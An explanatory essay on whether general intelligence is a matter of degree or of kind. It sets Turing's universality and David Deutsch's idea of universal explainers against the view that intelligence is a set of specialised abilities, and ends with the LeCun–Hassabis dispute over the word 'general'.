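# Is intelligence a matter of degree? Task effectiveness, efficiency and universality

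## What the question is, and three claims it contains

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many different kinds of problem. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether it comes in degrees. Some hold that a mind either has it or lacks it. Others hold that minds have more or less of it, and that what people call general intelligence is a collection of abilities, some useful for more kinds of task than others. The answer affects how researchers compare people with other animals, and what they would accept as artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with general ability.

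To see where the disagreement starts, suppose two computers can run exactly the same programs and have as much memory as they need, but one is a billion times faster. Both have to check whether a logical formula is true for every combination of true and false values of the simple statements in it. The textbook method, the truth table, gives each combination its own row, so a formula with 30 simple statements needs 2³⁰ rows, a little over a billion. The fast computer, at a billion rows a second, finishes in about one second, while the slow one, at one row a second, takes about 34 years.

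Are the two computers equally capable? Given enough time, either could settle any formula the other could. But nobody who needs a formula checked this afternoon would accept the slow computer as a substitute. Each additional statement doubles the table, so being a billion times faster lets the fast computer handle only 30 more statements in the same time. At 60 statements, it also needs more than 36 years.

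### What it means to run the same programs

The idea that very different machines can have the same repertoire comes from work the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing wanted an exact account of what a person can calculate by following rules, so he described an imaginary device, now known as the Turing machine. It has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite list of rules determines everything it does. Each rule specifies, for a given state and the symbol being read, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

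A machine can add numbers by a procedure that requires no grasp of what addition is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a worked example. Each number is written as a block of strokes, with one extra stroke so that zero has a mark of its own. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts with a block of four strokes and a block of five, separated by a gap. It erases the first stroke, fills the gap with a stroke, then goes back and erases one more. The remaining eight strokes stand for 7.

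That machine can only add. Turing also showed how to construct a single machine that can do the work of any other. The rules of any Turing machine are a finite string of symbols, so they can be written on a tape. The universal machine has another machine's rules on one stretch of its tape and a record of that machine's current situation on another: its state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape. It finds the rule that fits the situation, writes out the situation that results, and repeats. A new list of rules turns it, in effect, into a different machine. A laptop works on the same principle when it runs a chess program and then a payroll program. Universality is the ability, with enough time and memory, to carry out any computation that any computer can. Turing also proved that universal machines have limits. For instance, no Turing machine can determine, for every Turing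 machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol.

The words "any computation" rest on the Church–Turing thesis, put forward independently by Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains, an effective method, such as the truth table, has finitely many exact instructions, gives its result in a finite number of steps, and could in principle be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity.

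The same entry warns against overextending the thesis. Church and Turing were writing about the rote work of human clerks, and their arguments do not establish that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, including brains. That is a separate claim about the laws of physics, and it is still open. So an argument from the universality of computers to the generality of minds needs more than the Church–Turing thesis.

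The original thesis doesn't concern speed either. According to one version of a separate "extended" thesis, a Turing machine can match any other device with a limited slowdown. If the device takes T steps, the Turing machine takes at most Tᵏ, for some fixed k that depends on the problem. Researchers are still debating whether quantum computers refute the extended thesis. Even if it holds, the slowdown can be severe, since with k = 2, a problem that takes the device a million steps could take the Turing machine a trillion.

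### Unlimited memory and finite machines

Turing's definition deliberately includes an infinite tape and no time limit. Without these assumptions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Turing machines points out, some function might not count as computable merely because the machine ran out of memory or time. But this means some computable functions may be impossible to compute in practice, because they need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

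Strictly speaking, then, no physical computer is universal, because its memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory in total has at most 2ⁿ different states. Suppose it reads a message once, bit by bit, and must decide whether the second half repeats the first. If each half is n + 1 bits long, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible first halves, twice as many as there are states, so at least two of them leave the machine in the same state. If the second half is a copy of one of these two, the machine must give the same answer whichever of them was the first half, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. A machine with more memory can handle longer messages, but it still fails on some that are longer again.

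Turing (1950) addressed this sort of worry in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A real computer has a finite store, but only a finite part of any store is ever in use, and "we can imagine more and more being added as required". On that reading, universality belongs to a design together with a supply of memory, and a physical computer with fixed memory is universal only in a loose sense. Turing claimed that digital computers are universal provided that they have adequate storage and that speed is ignored. Under those conditions, even Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design of wheels and cards that he never completed, is universal. Turing estimated that it would have run about 100 times slower than the computer then working at Manchester, which was itself one of the slower machines of its day.

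So universality in this sense is old and easy to achieve, and a machine can have it while being of very little use. Memory, however, is more than a technical proviso in Turing's paper. The Manchester computer could store about 165,000 bits, and so had about 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states. Critics complained that machines show little diversity of behaviour, and Turing answered that this was just a way of saying that they had little storage. If that is right, the variety of things a machine does, which many people would take as a sign of generality, depends on storage, which comes in degrees.

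### Five terms

The two computers differ in some respects but not in others. Ordinary words such as "capable" or "powerful" don't make clear which respect is meant, so this report uses the following terms to distinguish them.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| In-principle capability | What a system could do if time, memory, energy and data were unlimited | A clerk with endless paper could multiply two million-digit numbers by the school method, though at one pair of digits a second the job would take over 30,000 years |
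| Task effectiveness | How well a system performs given tasks with the resources it actually has | How many of tonight's forty orders a cook gets right, in this kitchen and with these pans |
| Efficiency | How much a system achieves for the time, computation, energy or experience it uses | Two learners pass the same driving test, one after 20 hours of lessons and the other after 60 |
| Budget | The stated amount of time, computation, money or data allowed for a task | Three hours and no notes in a written examination |
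| Range | The set of tasks on which an ability works to a stated standard within a stated budget | The locks that a locksmith can open within ten minutes without damage |

Range has no definite size until someone states the standard and the budget. With a whole day and permission to drill, the locksmith can open many more locks. Efficiency likewise depends on what one counts, and the slow computer may well be more efficient if the measure is electricity. The two computers have the same in-principle capability, assuming neither runs out of memory, but their ranges differ if each has only an afternoon.

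### Three claims

People who argue about whether intelligence is general often run three claims together.

One claim concerns whether generality is a difference in degree or in kind. Someone can draw a line across almost any graded quantity, as an examiner does with a pass mark, without making the quantity all-or-nothing. Generality is a difference in kind only if there is a boundary that would exist whether or not anyone drew it. Computers have such a boundary: an adding machine that runs a billion times faster still only adds, whereas a slow universal machine with enough memory can eventually do whatever the fast one does. The question is whether minds divide in the same way. The statement that some system has "reached" general intelligence is ambiguous until its author explains which kind of line is meant.

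If intelligence comes in degrees, a further question is whether one number can capture it or whether it takes several. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum of opinion, from "realists", who take intelligence to be a single capacity measurable across all systems, to "pluralists", who take it to be many capacities with no common measure. For example, desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, a method that suits featureless ground but would do badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. A realist would say that ants and forest animals have different approximate solutions to one problem, path planning, while a pluralist would say that the observer has read that "one problem" into two quite different ways of life.

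If one system does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, we can rank it higher without a common scale. If each does better on some tasks, ranking them requires weighting the tasks, and reasonable people can choose different weights. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a weighted average of this kind. A system gets a score between 0 and 1 on each task, and its generality is its expected score over a stated distribution of tasks. This makes generality a matter of degree without assuming that an inner quantity called intelligence produces the scores. The paper also points out that the average is flawed, because two systems can have the same one even if the first fails only on trivial tasks and the second only on the hardest. It therefore adds a second quantity for how success is spread over easy and hard tasks, which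 is some reason to doubt that a single figure is enough even for breadth of performance.

The remaining claim is about speed and efficiency. On one account, these are properties of a mind's equipment. A mathematician who borrows a faster calculator does not become a better mathematician, and likewise a mind that runs faster, or on less energy, has better hardware but the same intelligence. On the other account, a large part of intelligence is finding answers with a tolerable amount of time and energy. The truth table helps to show why someone might think so. Filling one in takes no insight, and the method settles every propositional formula. If efficiency counts for nothing, a clerk who fills in rows is as good at this part of logic as anyone could be.

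Both attitudes appear in Turing's paper. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The new question was whether a computer could do well in the game if it had adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and the right program. Here Turing treated speed and memory as equipment that could be added as needed. But Turing also made a forecast that specified limits on storage and time. In about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine that needed 34 years for each reply would be no use in that test, whatever it could do in principle.

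Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone may accept degrees but reject a single scale, holding that each ability has its own range on a given budget and that there is no meaningful total. Someone else may accept both degrees and a single scale but ignore the resources a system needs, by averaging over all tasks what it would achieve with unlimited computing time. One can also consistently believe in a threshold with degrees above it, so that every general mind can in principle reach the same things but some get there much sooner. A threshold can also include a budget, for example if a mind counts as general only when it could learn any trade within a working lifetime. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their own category of realism similarly combines two separable beliefs, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing, though in AI research the two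 tend to be held together.

Some combinations fit together better than others. If someone treats both speed and memory as mere equipment, the only remaining difference between two universal computers is their programs, and either computer can load the other's. That person could easily conclude that the two computers are equals, and that the only important question about a machine is whether it is universal.

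### The categorical view and the scalar view

The categorical view is that generality is a property a system either has or lacks. In its strongest form, the view holds that a system is general if, given enough time and memory, it can extend its abilities to everything of the relevant kind. Any other system has a limit that no amount of time or memory removes, and there is no intermediate case. General systems may still differ enormously in speed, knowledge and skill, but these are differences in progress so far, and any of them could catch up. A defender of the view has to specify what "everything of the relevant kind" covers. If it covers computations, Babbage's engine would have been general, so most defenders will want something more demanding, such as the ability to create every possible explanation. The physicist David Deutsch calls beings with this ability universal explainers.

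The scalar view is that intelligence, including its generality, is a matter of degree. Its strongest form starts from the fact that every known system works with finite time, memory and data. What a system accomplishes with them is the only ability it ever exercises and the only one anyone else can observe. That ability varies in amount from task to task and can cover a wider or narrower range of tasks, but adding one more task never turns it into a different kind of ability. On this view, a special intelligence is an ability that works on a limited range of tasks, however wide, and human intelligence is a set of these abilities, some with a very wide range. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have disagreed in public over whether such a set should be called "general". Someone who holds the scalar view can still use the word, just as people call some rivers long without assuming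 that a river becomes long at a particular length.

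## The argument that generality is all or nothing

### Reason as a universal instrument

The idea that minds divide into general and special ones is much older than computers. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that had human bodies and copied human actions as closely as possible, and he proposed two tests for telling them from people. First, such a machine might utter words, or even cry out when touched in a certain place, but it would never arrange words in new ways to answer whatever people said to it. Second, it might do many things as well as any person, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

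Both tests rely on a contrast between reason and mechanism. Reason, Descartes wrote, is "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", whereas the organs of a machine need a particular arrangement for each particular action. He judged it "morally impossible" for one machine to have enough organs to behave sensibly in every situation, meaning that this would not happen in practice, though it is logically possible. His line between minds and machines therefore depends partly on a guess about how many organs a machine could have. Almost exactly three centuries later, Turing's universal machine undermined the assumption that each new action requires a new part, because it can perform new tasks when the rules on its tape change, without any change to its parts.

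Descartes thought that reason does not come in degrees. He believed that every person has it completely, and that people differ only in such things as quickness of thought, clearness of imagination and memory. Philosophers of the time called these accidents, features that a thing can have more or less of without becoming a different kind of thing. He thought animals have no reason at all. He argued that even people of very low intellect can put words together to make their thoughts understood, and people born deaf invent signs, but magpies and parrots pronounce words without showing that they understand them. Since some animals are more capable than others of their species, he thought the best ape would surely speak at least as well as the slowest child unless the two had wholly different souls.

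That inference is weak. Two species can differ in degree without overlapping, just as the tallest mouse is shorter than the shortest adult giraffe. Descartes made a better argument from the fact that some animals outdo people at one task but show no ability at many others. A clock made of wheels and weights keeps time more accurately than any person, yet nobody concludes that it has more reason. If this is right, excelling at a single task, by however much, is not evidence of generality.

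### Deutsch's argument

David Deutsch's division between universal explainers and everything else is similar, but has no need of a soul. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), answers the worry that AGIs might become so good at thinking that humans would be to them as insects are to humans. With one unstated step written out, the argument is:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
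2. Any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other, which means reproducing its computations.
3. The human brain is a computer of this sort.
4. The emulation can fall short only in speed or memory, and technology can equalise both.
5. Therefore human brains can think anything that an AGI can.

A universal set of operations can be very small. Engineers can build the logic of any digital computer from copies of a single component, which outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. So it is plausible that a brain, with its billions of neurons, has all the operations it needs to be universal.

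In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch conceded that limits of speed and memory are real. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and some lists are so long that no human could find the answer within the age of the universe. But Deutsch argued that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

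He made a similar argument about specialised parts of the brain. Suppose love, or mathematical insight, depends on brain tissue that some person lacks. That tissue affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job. A person fitted with the device would gain the missing capacity.

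The Church–Turing thesis leaves open whether a machine can simulate a brain, so Deutsch uses physics to support the first premise. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, he said that a universal quantum computer can perform any computation that a physical object can, and that an ordinary universal machine can compute the same functions. If he is right, and if a brain is only a physical object, some program does whatever a brain does. Pinker, a psychologist, accepted that such a machine is possible in theory. He questioned whether a simulated mind would feel anything, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer, because its conclusion is about what minds can work out.

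In chapter 3 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch applies the same reasoning to the astrophysicist Martin Rees's speculation that parts of reality may lie beyond the capacity of human brains, just as quantum theory lies beyond a chimpanzee. If "capacity" means speed and memory, Deutsch replies, people can make up the shortfall with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it means something that automation could not supply, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

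The second half of the dilemma overlooks a possibility. A fact that humans cannot explain might still have an explanation that some other mind could find, without being supernatural. Deutsch gave a fuller defence when Patel asked what could show that some interesting problems are insoluble. He agreed that no experiment could refute his view, which he called a philosophical theory. But he said that anyone who declares something impossible owes an explanation of why it is. For undecidable propositions, mathematicians have proofs that provide this explanation. A bare suspicion that there is a limit could support any claim, including the claim that a robot had taken Patel's place a minute earlier.

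This is sensible advice for researchers, since people who assume a problem is beyond them are unlikely to solve it. It is much weaker as evidence that humans have no limit, because a mind with a limit might be unable to describe what it was missing, and so unable to produce the explanation Deutsch asks for.

### From universal computers to universal explainers

Deutsch himself pointed out in the dialogue Walker hosted that the chip in a modern washing machine is a universal computer too. Manufacturers once designed special circuits for washing machines, but general-purpose chips became so cheap that it now costs less to program one. Yet the chip has no ideas. Deutsch said that a universal machine lacks knowledge. It can run a program for speaking any language, but it does not come with that program.

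The argument involves two kinds of universality. Computational universality is a property of hardware, and a great many cheap devices have it, within the limits of their memory. Explanatory universality, which makes something a universal explainer, is a property of a program, and only this kind separates people from washing machines. Deutsch doesn't confuse the two, but readers often do, because he moves between them when he argues that nothing could think thoughts that we couldn't.

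Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that creating an explanation means guessing and then criticising the guess. His example is a prehistoric learner who watches somebody cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To copy a new and complicated procedure, the learner has to guess what each action is for, and many of the guesses will be wrong. Adjusting confidence in existing ideas will not supply a new one. A chess program, by contrast, improves when programmers confine its search ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide to play for the most interesting position, or invent another game.

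Chapter 6 of *The Beginning of Infinity* gives a reason to think this ability is all or nothing. It describes a pattern that Deutsch calls the jump to universality, in which a small improvement to a system suddenly gives it unlimited reach. For example, a numeral system with a separate sign for each number can represent only as many numbers as it has signs. Once people adopt the rule that a digit's value depends on its place, ten signs are enough to write every whole number, and adding another sign would not let them write any more.

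The example also shows that a system is universal only for a given domain. Decimal numerals without a point or a fraction bar can represent every whole number but not one half. A mathematician can define the whole numbers precisely and prove that the numerals cover them. Nobody has defined "all explanations" that precisely, so nobody can prove that human thought covers them. The jump to universality in numerals makes a similar jump in minds more plausible, but doesn't establish that one occurred.

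Deutsch is more cautious on this point than many of his followers. In chapter 7, he says he is guessing that every true AI would be a universal explainer. He says other levels of universality could conceivably exist between the two, and attributes such as consciousness might have levels of their own. But he "tentatively" assumes that these attributes cannot come separately, because they all seem to have arrived in humans in one jump and he knows of no plausible argument that they can.

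He also accepts that imperfect imitation of a human and performance of specialised functions "exist in degrees". A chatbot could get steadily better at passing for a person, he argues, without coming any closer to thinking. Deutsch and Siskin's recorded talk, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, makes the same point: "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carried, Deutsch wrote that nobody was then any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. So someone who holds the scalar view and measures how well systems perform tasks would object to little in Deutsch except his denial that the measurements have anything to do with thinking.

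### Nothing higher ahead

Deutsch's argument implies that human beings differ in kind from anything less intelligent, and that nothing more intelligent could differ in kind from them. Other writers have reached one or both of these conclusions with different arguments.

Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence holds that almost every process that is not obviously simple carries out computations of equal sophistication. Some very simple sets of rules are computationally universal, and Wolfram expects the same of a great many natural processes. If he is right, no mind could be computationally more sophisticated than ours, which agrees with Deutsch. But the principle also implies that many things nobody considers intelligent are as computationally sophisticated as human brains, so it doesn't support a line between humans and other animals. Drawing that line requires another criterion,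 and Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* describes how hard it has been to find one. Researchers began looking for abstract thinking in animals, as distinct from instinct, in the late nineteenth century, but by the middle of the twentieth it was clear that cues the observers had missed could often explain the animals' behavior.

Another argument starts from what whole societies can accomplish. Human civilisation has built aircraft and rockets and sends messages across the world, and chimpanzees would never do any of this if their intelligence stayed as it is. People who make this argument can't think of anything comparably useful that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, could do but human civilisation could not do before the universe ended. They grant that such a mind might have a larger working memory, follow many lines of thought at once, and solve in a short time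 what would take human scientists centuries. But they consider these differences of degree, and place the last difference in kind somewhere between chimpanzees and humans.

Unlike Deutsch's version, this one has a budget, though a very generous one. It also shifts the comparison from individuals to groups. No human has ever designed and built a rocket alone from raw materials, so the example shows what many people can do over many generations with language, writing and schools. Part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may therefore come from how well each species shares and stores what its members learn. Researchers' direct tests of chimpanzees are better evidence about individual minds than rockets are.

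Critics have asked what a chimpanzee would have concluded if it had compared itself with an ant shortly before humans appeared. It could have listed many things that chimpanzees do and ants never will, but it could not have named anything beyond chimpanzees' abilities. Defenders answer that people can describe problems they can't solve, whereas a chimpanzee has no language to describe one. This difference is real, but it supports the defenders only for problems that human language can express, and the two sides disagree about whether those are all the problems there are.

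A related claim is that "superintelligence" is a misleading name for better equipment. The argument is that a machine with faster components, more memory and the ability to share what it learns with copies of itself would still perform the same mental operations as a person. One version includes a fixed list of the ways any system can resolve conflicting demands, with the conclusion that no mind could ever find another.

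How convincing this is depends on what counts as the same operation. If operations are defined as broadly as "searching" and "drawing an inference", a superintelligence does nothing new, but neither does a human compared with a chimpanzee, or arguably with a rat. If they are defined as narrowly as long division or proof by contradiction, humans have acquired new ones within recorded history and could presumably acquire more. The argument requires a level of description at which humans differ from chimpanzees but nothing could differ from humans in the same way. Deutsch proposes explanation, and he at least offers an account of why there would be no level above it, which the equipment argument alone does not.

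### Finite memory and finite time

No brain has unlimited memory, so by the strict definition none is universal. Critics conclude that a quantitative limit becomes a qualitative one, because a mind cannot entertain a theory that is too large for it to hold. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique of Deutsch, calls it a category mistake to infer actual cognitive performance from theoretical universality, and compares the inference to treating all universal computers as equally capable.

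The usual reply, which comes from Turing, is that people can add memory as they need it. Deutsch also told Patel that nobody can understand computational universality without separating what a machine could compute from how much time and memory it has. Even if the universe contained only a finite amount of matter for computing, he said, that limit would come from outside, and people could still choose what to think about within it.

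The separation is legitimate, and computer science depends on it, but it works better for storage than for time. A theory might be understandable only to someone who has compared each of a million facts with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A scholar with unlimited notebooks who made one comparison a second, without sleeping, would need nearly 16,000 years. The notebooks solve the storage problem, but the scholar still has no prospect of understanding the theory. It is fine to say that the scholar "can" understand it in principle, as long as nobody concludes that the scholar will.

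### Who does the thinking

The scholar could have a computer make the comparisons, which is what Deutsch means by equalising. One difficulty is that this takes time and money. If an AGI arrives with a million times the memory of a person, people do not become its equals as soon as someone shows how to match it in principle. The AGI can also use any new technology itself, so the gap may remain even while both sides improve.

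Another difficulty is that the equalised system is a human plus a machine, and the machine may be doing most of the thinking. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* argues that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence rather than preserve the one people have now. Deutsch sees no sharp change, because people have thought with the aid of technology since they invented writing and tallying. *The Beginning of Infinity* quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone.

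Einstein used his pencil to write down intermediate results, which he then read and reasoned with further, so the important steps passed through his own mind. A person who asks a machine for an answer and receives only a number has nothing comparable to work with. Many cases fall in between, and devices that connect directly to the brain may one day make the distinction pointless. But if every kind of help counts, the conclusion becomes trivial, because if people ever build an AGI, they could "solve" any problem it can solve by asking it.

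### Running a program and understanding it

Filling in a truth table takes no insight, and neither does carrying out any other computation step by step in a notebook. A young child could learn to get every row right but might have no idea why anyone would want the result, and could not reconstruct the rules after forgetting them. Understanding, in the ordinary sense, means being able to relate an idea to other things one knows and use it in new ways. People often understand things they have never computed, such as why a certain sum would take too long to finish.

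Deutsch would agree, because he holds that understanding requires the right program as well as adequate hardware. But then it's not clear how he gets from the premise that brains can emulate any computer to the conclusion that humans can think anything an AGI can. His remarks on apes illustrate this gap. When Patel asked him about people who struggle to read, he said that an ape's brain could probably run a fully human mind. He thought that programming it would require intricate changes to the ape's neurons and would be highly immoral, because it would create a person inside deficient hardware.

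It doesn't follow that apes, as they are now, can understand quantum theory. If programmers put a person in an ape's brain and that person came to understand the theory, it would be that person's achievement. The same reasoning applies to humans. If a human brain with enough extra memory could run the program of some superior mind, that would show that the hardware was good enough, but not that the brain's owner could follow the superior mind's ideas.

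Deutsch can answer that the two cases differ because human minds already have a program that can reach every explanation and ape minds do not. That may be true, but it is the claim in dispute, and the theory of computation doesn't establish it. Demis Hassabis also appeals to Turing machines to defend the word "general", and his argument has the same gap.

In the dialogue with Pinker that Walker hosted, Deutsch did offer an independent reason to think that a mind with any built-in limit would eventually get stuck. Nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. If people in 1900 had been asked how to generate enough electricity for the year 2000, none of them would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom. A machine built in 1900 that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power, and Deutsch argued that every other restriction on its ideas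 would lead to a dead end sooner or later.

This is a good argument against building a mind that has forbidden topics. It is less useful for deciding whether humans are free of such limits, because a species could make rapid progress for several centuries and still reach a dead end later. Pinker accepted that such a machine would need no constraints on its knowledge, but asked why its goals should be unconstrained too. Deutsch answered that a creative system has to choose between lines of research, and would reach another dead end if it could not change the values it used to choose.

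Earlier in the conversation, Pinker had described intelligence as a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems in some environments, and had argued that specialisation is much more efficient. He saw no reason to want a single system that both converses and drives, and added that it would be unwise to play video games on a washing machine's chip. Deutsch agreed that graphics and other input and output will always need special hardware, but he did not accept that a mind restricted to a fixed set of tasks could be creative.

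### A boundary without a test

Deutsch offers no behavioural test for whether a system is a universal explainer, which makes the line between universal explainers and everything else harder to assess. His reasons are that an AGI has no fixed function against which anyone could check its outputs, and that it may refuse to show what it can do. He also rejects the idea that a program is closer to being a person the longer it keeps the judge of a Turing test unsure. But he shares what he takes to be Turing's view, that people will know an AGI when they see one.

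Patel pressed Deutsch with cases on both sides of the line. A cat may open a door by climbing on a worktop and jumping at the handle, although it has never seen another cat do this, which looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch attributed this to very sophisticated inherited programs, like those that guide a wolf between trees it has never seen. In his view, the wolf's genes contain the knowledge, and another wolf in the same circumstances would do the same thing. He said that telling a story about a wolf requires much less elaborate programming but does require creativity, and that no animal does it.

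In the other direction, Patel cited a survey that put between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that a difference affecting so many people could not be a matter of hardware. In his view, they live in what amounts to another culture and could learn the skills if they wanted to enough, just as some of his relatives quickly learned languages they had never meant to speak when they had to emigrate. He made an exception for severe brain damage, but added that near the borderline the two kinds of case do not differ much.

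Each answer is possible, but together they mean that a cat's success at a new task does not show that it has any creativity, and a person's failure at a simple task does not show that they lack it. The categorical view is consistent with both observations because Deutsch does not use performance to decide who has creativity.

Some critics doubt that there is a definite line. Peter (2012), who reviewed *The Beginning of Infinity* on the Bayesian Investor Blog, found "universal explainer" no more convincing as a boundary for rights than attempts to date when a fetus becomes a person. He could imagine advanced AIs deciding that humans think in universal terms too rarely to qualify, or that monkeys are on their way to doing so. Other critics ask at what IQ universality begins, and why someone ten points lower should lack it. Defenders answer that a broken laptop doesn't show that laptops are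 not universal computers. That answer covers injury and illness, but not how the ability evolved. If the line is definite, at some point parents without the ability would have had a child with it.

A boundary can still be sharp even if nobody can find it. A computer program either stops eventually or runs for ever, though no general method determines which. The lack of a test therefore does not refute Deutsch, but it does prevent his view from predicting much about what a given mind will do. For example, he holds that people could already create explanations hundreds of thousands of years ago, and that their cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that in a typical generation nobody invented anything.

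## The argument that general intelligence is a set of special intelligences

Deutsch's argument is about what minds could do with as much time and memory as they liked. The opposing argument is about what they get done without that luxury. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Every finite system, held to a given standard on a given budget, does well on some tasks and badly on others.
2. Each of its abilities is therefore a special intelligence, with a limited range.
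3. When people call a mind general, they mean that it has an ability, or a bundle of abilities, with a very wide range.
4. A range can be slightly wider or much wider, so "general" and "special" differ only in degree.

Few people would deny that finite systems have strengths and weaknesses, but Deutsch would object to the argument's account of "general". He thinks people have a program that can keep extending its own range, and that no collection of fixed abilities, however large, is equivalent to such a program. A defender can answer that extending one's range is an ability like any other. Almost every child learns to talk without lessons, but very few people learn to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, so the ability to learn seems to have a range too.

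### Comparing ranges

In a hypothetical list of 120 tasks, each with a standard and a budget, ability A covers tasks 1 to 60, ability B covers tasks 1 to 20, and ability C covers tasks 50 to 120. A is wider than B because it covers every task B does and 40 more, so no choice of weights can put B ahead.

A and C are harder to compare, because each covers tasks that the other doesn't. C leads by 71 to 60 if every task counts equally, but A leads by 100 to 71 if tasks 1 to 40 count double. Both abilities cover tasks 50 to 60, so the result depends on the 49 tasks that only A covers and the 60 that only C covers. A leads if those 49 tasks count, on average, more than about 1.22 times as much as the 60, but nothing about the two abilities determines how much each task should count.

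Even with equal weights, the scores depend on how someone chose to divide the tasks. If that person had split tasks 1 and 2 into ten smaller tasks each, A would lead by 78 to 71 without having gained any skill.

A system with both A and C would perform all 120 tasks, and an observer might think it has one general ability when it has two. Training could reveal the mistake, because practice that improved only A would not improve the system's performance on tasks 61 to 120. So the argument doesn't settle how to compare wide ranges of tasks that only partly overlap, or whether a wide range comes from one ability or many.

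### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a recent podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (December 2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

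LeCun's main example was chess, at which he said humans "suck". Choosing a good move involves exploring a tree of possible continuations, and people are too slow and have too little memory to explore much of it. In a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he said that if people had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess. He added that people once made careers as mathematicians by filling in tables of logarithms, which computers now do far better.

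Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it is learning. But he said generality is about what is possible in theory, and that the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) as approximate Turing machines. He also drew a different lesson from chess. He found it amazing that humans, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented the game at all, along with everything from science to the 747.

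Hassabis was making two separate arguments. The appeal to Turing machines concerns what brains can do in principle, and it doesn't close the gap already described between running a program and understanding it. The appeal to chess and the 747 concerns what people have achieved with the brains they have, and someone who holds the scalar view can accept all of it. Hassabis even called brains "extremely general", which implies that generality comes in degrees. LeCun blamed human weakness at chess on a shortage of speed and memory, the same limits that Hassabis set aside. So the two men may not disagree much about brains, but they disagree about whether those limits should count when we call a mind "general".

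They also largely agreed about the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both thought current models fell short of human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said they were "nowhere near" it. LeCun considers human intelligence specialized, but in the conversation with Manyika he said he had no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in every domain.

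### The chess argument in full

LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the dispute in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They take Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, as the limit of how far a human can adapt to chess. Yet he is not good at chess compared with the best programs, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult. They conclude that people call Carlsen good only because they compare him with other people, and that humans as a species are bad at chess.

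Whether chess is within the range of human intelligence depends on the standard. Most people could beat most beginners after a year of lessons, but no one can beat the best available program. If the best machine sets the standard, the range of human intelligence shrinks whenever engineers improve a machine, even though people have not changed. Human players did not get worse in 1997, for example, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Chess shows that human ability has a ceiling that is low compared with what is physically possible, but it is weaker evidence about how many kinds of task people can do reasonably well.

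Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis by distinguishing two things he might mean. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, is the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They deny that humans have either. They argue that even if a brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, a person with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, we feel general because we "can't perceive our blind spots".

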